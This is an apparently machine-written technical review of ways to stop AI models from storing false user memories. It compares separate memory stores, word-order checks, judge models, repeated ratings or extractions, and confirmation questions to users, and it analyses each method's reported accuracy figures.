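With the speaker recorded, software can enforce the rule that the assistant's statements alone can't establish facts about the user, which would block "Is vegetarian". But the rule has to allow for short confirmations. If the assistant asks "Are you vegetarian?" and the user says "Yes", the user has established the fact, but a check that searched only the user's messages for "vegetarian" would reject this correct memory.

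### Separate stores in MemGuard

In *MemGuard*, a language model splits each conversation into single facts and labels each one as a lasting fact, a dated event or a recurring habit. It then reads the conversation again for anything it missed. The system compares each new fact with up to 20 similar memories of the same type, and the model adds it, uses it to revise an existing memory, or skips it. The friend's recovery after taking ibuprofen is a dated event, so it can't overwrite the lasting fact about asthma.

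None of these steps checks a finished memory against the conversation. The second reading is meant to find missing facts, not false ones, and the extraction prompt tells the model to err on the side of extracting too much. But it also tells the model to leave out unverified inferences and mark uncertain facts, which may prevent some false memories regardless of the number of stores.

The model also assigns some memories the wrong type. In a sample of 100, it chose the same type as human labellers for 89. If it files a change of job as an event and the old job as a lasting fact, the system won't compare the two and may keep the old job as current.

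MemGuard measured false memories, and its accuracy on HaluMem-Medium was 89.53%. The best earlier system, the version of Mem0 that stores memories in a graph, scored 61.86%, which makes the gain 27.67 points. MemGuard reports that figure, but it also reports a gain of 28.27 points. The larger gain would require an earlier score of 61.26%, which no system in its results table has.

Much of this gain may come from the choice of models, since the earlier systems used GPT-4o both to write memories and to judge them. MemGuard calls the comparison conservative because GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4.1-mini, its own writing model. But when the researchers ran their system with GPT-4o on a random 20% of the benchmark, its accuracy was 74.53%, which is 12.67 points above the graph version of Mem0 and less than half the original gain. Some of the drop could be due to the smaller sample, and the table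 for this run should be read with caution because its three update rates add up to 120%.

The HaluMem results don't isolate the effect of separate stores, and the PerLTQA comparison scored only answers. A direct test would run HaluMem twice with the same models and extraction prompt, once with separate stores and once with a shared one, and compare the accuracy of the memories.

The method is also slow, taking 17.8 seconds on average to write ten memories, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS. The delay matters less if the assistant writes memories in the background, but the developer still pays for the extra model calls.

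### Matching words without a language model

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a memory is supported without using a language model. Each proposed memory comes with a value, such as "30-day" for a shop's return policy, and a quotation meant to support it. The software checks that the quotation occurs in the source, and then that every word of the value appears in the quotation in the same order, though other words may come between them.

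The researchers tested this rule on 60 correct memories and 179 false ones, built from 12 LongMemEval items that they had not used in development. The rule accepted all the correct memories and rejected all the false ones. A Qwen judge model accepted 72 of the false memories and rejected 3 of the correct ones.

The researchers created the false memories in this test with three templates, which inserted a negation, reordered words, or substituted words that weren't in the source. All three changes break the word-order rule, but leaving words out doesn't, so the rule can't catch lost qualifiers. If a user says "I do not eat meat", the value "eat meat" passes because both words appear in the right order. "Moving to Leeds" also passes if the user said "thinking of moving to Leeds".

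The rule also checks the value but not the person it belongs to, so "nut allergy" would pass as a fact about the user even if someone else has the allergy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The rule can also reject correct paraphrases, such as "vegan" for a user who only listed the foods they avoid. It is better suited to names, amounts and identifiers, which a memory should copy exactly.

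MemTxn also scored 17 to 24 points higher than ordinary semantic search on MemoryAgentBench's questions about changed facts, in five representative model settings. These scores are not evidence that the word-order rule prevents false memories, because they measure answers and the gain comes from a different part of the system, which shows the answering model only the newest of several conflicting facts.

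### How many unsupported memories pass a judge model

A judge model can accept a paraphrase that word matching would reject. *Memory Is a Derivation* tested judge models as write-time checks on 391 real memories from its DerivAudit study. By the study's reference labels, 313 were supported and 78 were not.

Three models each judged the memories under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the passages that the memory's writer had cited. In the second, it also saw other passages from the earlier conversation. In the third, it saw all of these passages and a list of everything that had to be true for the memory to be supported.

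| Judge | What it received | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
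| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history and list | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Every combination admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. With the wider history, Gemma and Llama kept more supported memories but also more unsupported ones. Adding the list helped Gemma considerably and Llama hardly at all. Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9% amounts to only six memories and could easily be chance.

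Gemma with the list was the strictest check. This is what it would do to the 391 memories:

| | Without a check | With Gemma's check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported memories stored | 78 | 46 |
| Supported memories stored | 313 | 294 |
| Unsupported share of the store | 19.9% | 13.5% |

The check removes 32 unsupported memories and 19 good ones. This may be worthwhile if a false memory does more harm than a missing one, but more than one in eight of the stored memories would still be unsupported. Given the same information, Qwen would remove 18 unsupported memories and 29 good ones.

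The cut-off also matters. Without tuning, Qwen admitted 96–99% of the unsupported memories, so the researchers tuned its cut-off on other conversations. Developers should set the cut-off with labelled memories from their own system, then test it on conversations they didn't use for tuning.

### Why a longer list made Gemma reject good memories

In a separate test, the researchers added two or four items to the list that the judge had to check for supported memories. Each added item was true and came from another supported memory in the same conversation. The memory being judged and the passages shown stayed the same.

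| Judge | No added items | Two added | Four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% accepted | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% accepted | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% accepted | Not tested | 35.5% |

*Memory Is a Derivation* calls this effect accumulated verification noise. Each extra item is another chance for the judge to flag something true as doubtful, and one such error can be enough to reject the memory.

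A rough calculation suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Memories in this study had about four parts each. If Gemma judged each part independently, it would have to pass each one about 98% of the time to accept 93.3% of the memories. Adding four items with the same pass rate would lower acceptance only to about 87%. For acceptance to fall to 2.6%, Gemma would have to pass each added item only about 41% of the time.

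The added items probably differed in an important way, because the judge may not have seen the evidence for them. They came from other memories, but the passages had been chosen for the memory being judged. A careful judge should answer "no" if asked whether those passages support everything on the list. The paper's prompt for this kind of check also says that the memory asserts every item on the list, which was untrue of the added items.

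The models' confidence also changed differently when items were added. Gemma's answers were almost always highly confident, so added items could change a confident "yes" to a confident "no". Adding four items lowered Qwen's confidence in 98.7% of the memories, but rarely below the cut-off.

Repeating the test with the supporting passages for the added items would help separate the two explanations. If Gemma still rejected most of the memories, the length of the list would be the problem. Until then, a developer should list only what the memory itself says and make sure the judge sees the evidence for each item.

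### Repeating the check or the extraction

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a language model rate five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well supported each proposed memory is. The system stores the memory if the average rating is at least 0.7. The check takes about a third of a second per memory.

They measured false memories by planting them. For each true fact, such as "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago", they wrote a false version with one detail changed, such as replacing Sweden with Germany, so half of the proposed memories were false. The counts below are for the model Qwen2.5-32B and are calculated from the published percentages.

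| Source of the facts | False memories stored | True memories stored |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations | 15 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 22 of 41 | 38 of 41 |
| Short synthetic texts | About 12 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The synthetic result is close to perfect, but Zhang and Li treat it as an upper bound because the texts are short and clear. On LoCoMo, the check rejected 21 of the 50 true facts. They attribute these rejections to facts that speakers only implied or spread over many messages.

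Even the results for real conversations may overstate how well the check works. Before testing each pair, the researchers put the true version into the memory store where the check looked for evidence, so the false version contradicted a memory that the check could find. In DerivAudit's labels of real memories, however, contradictions were rare, and most unsupported memories simply lacked evidence. In a real assistant, a stored false memory such as "User prefers Vim" could also count as evidence for copies of itself and help them pass the check.

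The study also scored answers on the real conversations, but those scores hardly changed, because the correct facts were already in the store.

Repeating the rating helped little. On the synthetic texts, going from one rating to ten reduced the false share of Qwen's stored memories from 6.9% to 5.6%, and changed the share for the other three models by half a percentage point or less. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced Qwen's share from 6.9% to 1.2% without any extra calls. Averaging several ratings evens out random variation, but if the judge gives the same false memory a high rating every time, the average will be high too.

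Repeating the extraction has the same limit. Suppose a developer runs extraction five times on a conversation and keeps only the memories that appear in at least three runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of keeping a particular false memory depends on how often the model produces it:

| Chance of the error in one run | Chance that it appears in at least three of five runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
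| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Voting removes occasional slips but makes frequent errors more likely to be stored. It can't catch an error the model makes every time. In Kwon's experiment, Mem0 turned a hedged remark about Alice into a confident statement in all ten trials. Five extractions would probably have agreed on the same false memory, and a developer who took their agreement as evidence of accuracy would have trusted it more.

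Using different models for the five runs helps only if they make different mistakes. Before adopting repeated extraction, a developer can run extraction ten times on a small set of conversations and check every memory against its source. If most of the false memories appear in eight or more runs, voting won't remove them.

### Asking the user

The assistant can ask, "Should I remember that you have a nut allergy?", and the user can reply that Ana is the one with the allergy. Asking can also catch a memory that matches the conversation but isn't true, such as one based on a joke. The assistant should keep the reply as a source so a later check can find it.

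If a system asks users to approve each memory, their workload depends on how many it tries to store. The 65 ChatGPT users with memories in the data-donation study had about 32 each, so answering a question about each one over several months might be tolerable. On HaluMem-Medium, MemOS stored about 3,600 memories per invented user, too many for anyone to review carefully.

A developer could have the assistant ask users only about the memories that a judge model rejects. In the Gemma example, that would mean 51 questions for 391 memories. If users answered every question correctly, the assistant would recover the 19 good memories and still leave out the 32 unsupported ones. But the 46 unsupported memories that Gemma accepted would still be stored.

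It therefore makes sense to ask the user about some memories because of the harm an error could do, whatever the judge decides. An allergy is worth asking about even if the judge is confident, while a taste in music probably isn't. The wording matters too, because people may simply agree with a plausible suggestion. "Who has the nut allergy?" gives the user less to agree with than "You have a nut allergy, right?"

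The assistant can also wait to ask the user about a memory until the memory is about to affect what it does. For example, a user who has just asked for dinner ideas has a good reason to answer a question about allergies carefully. Until then, the assistant should treat the memory as unconfirmed. Otherwise, it may use the memory in other answers before checking it.
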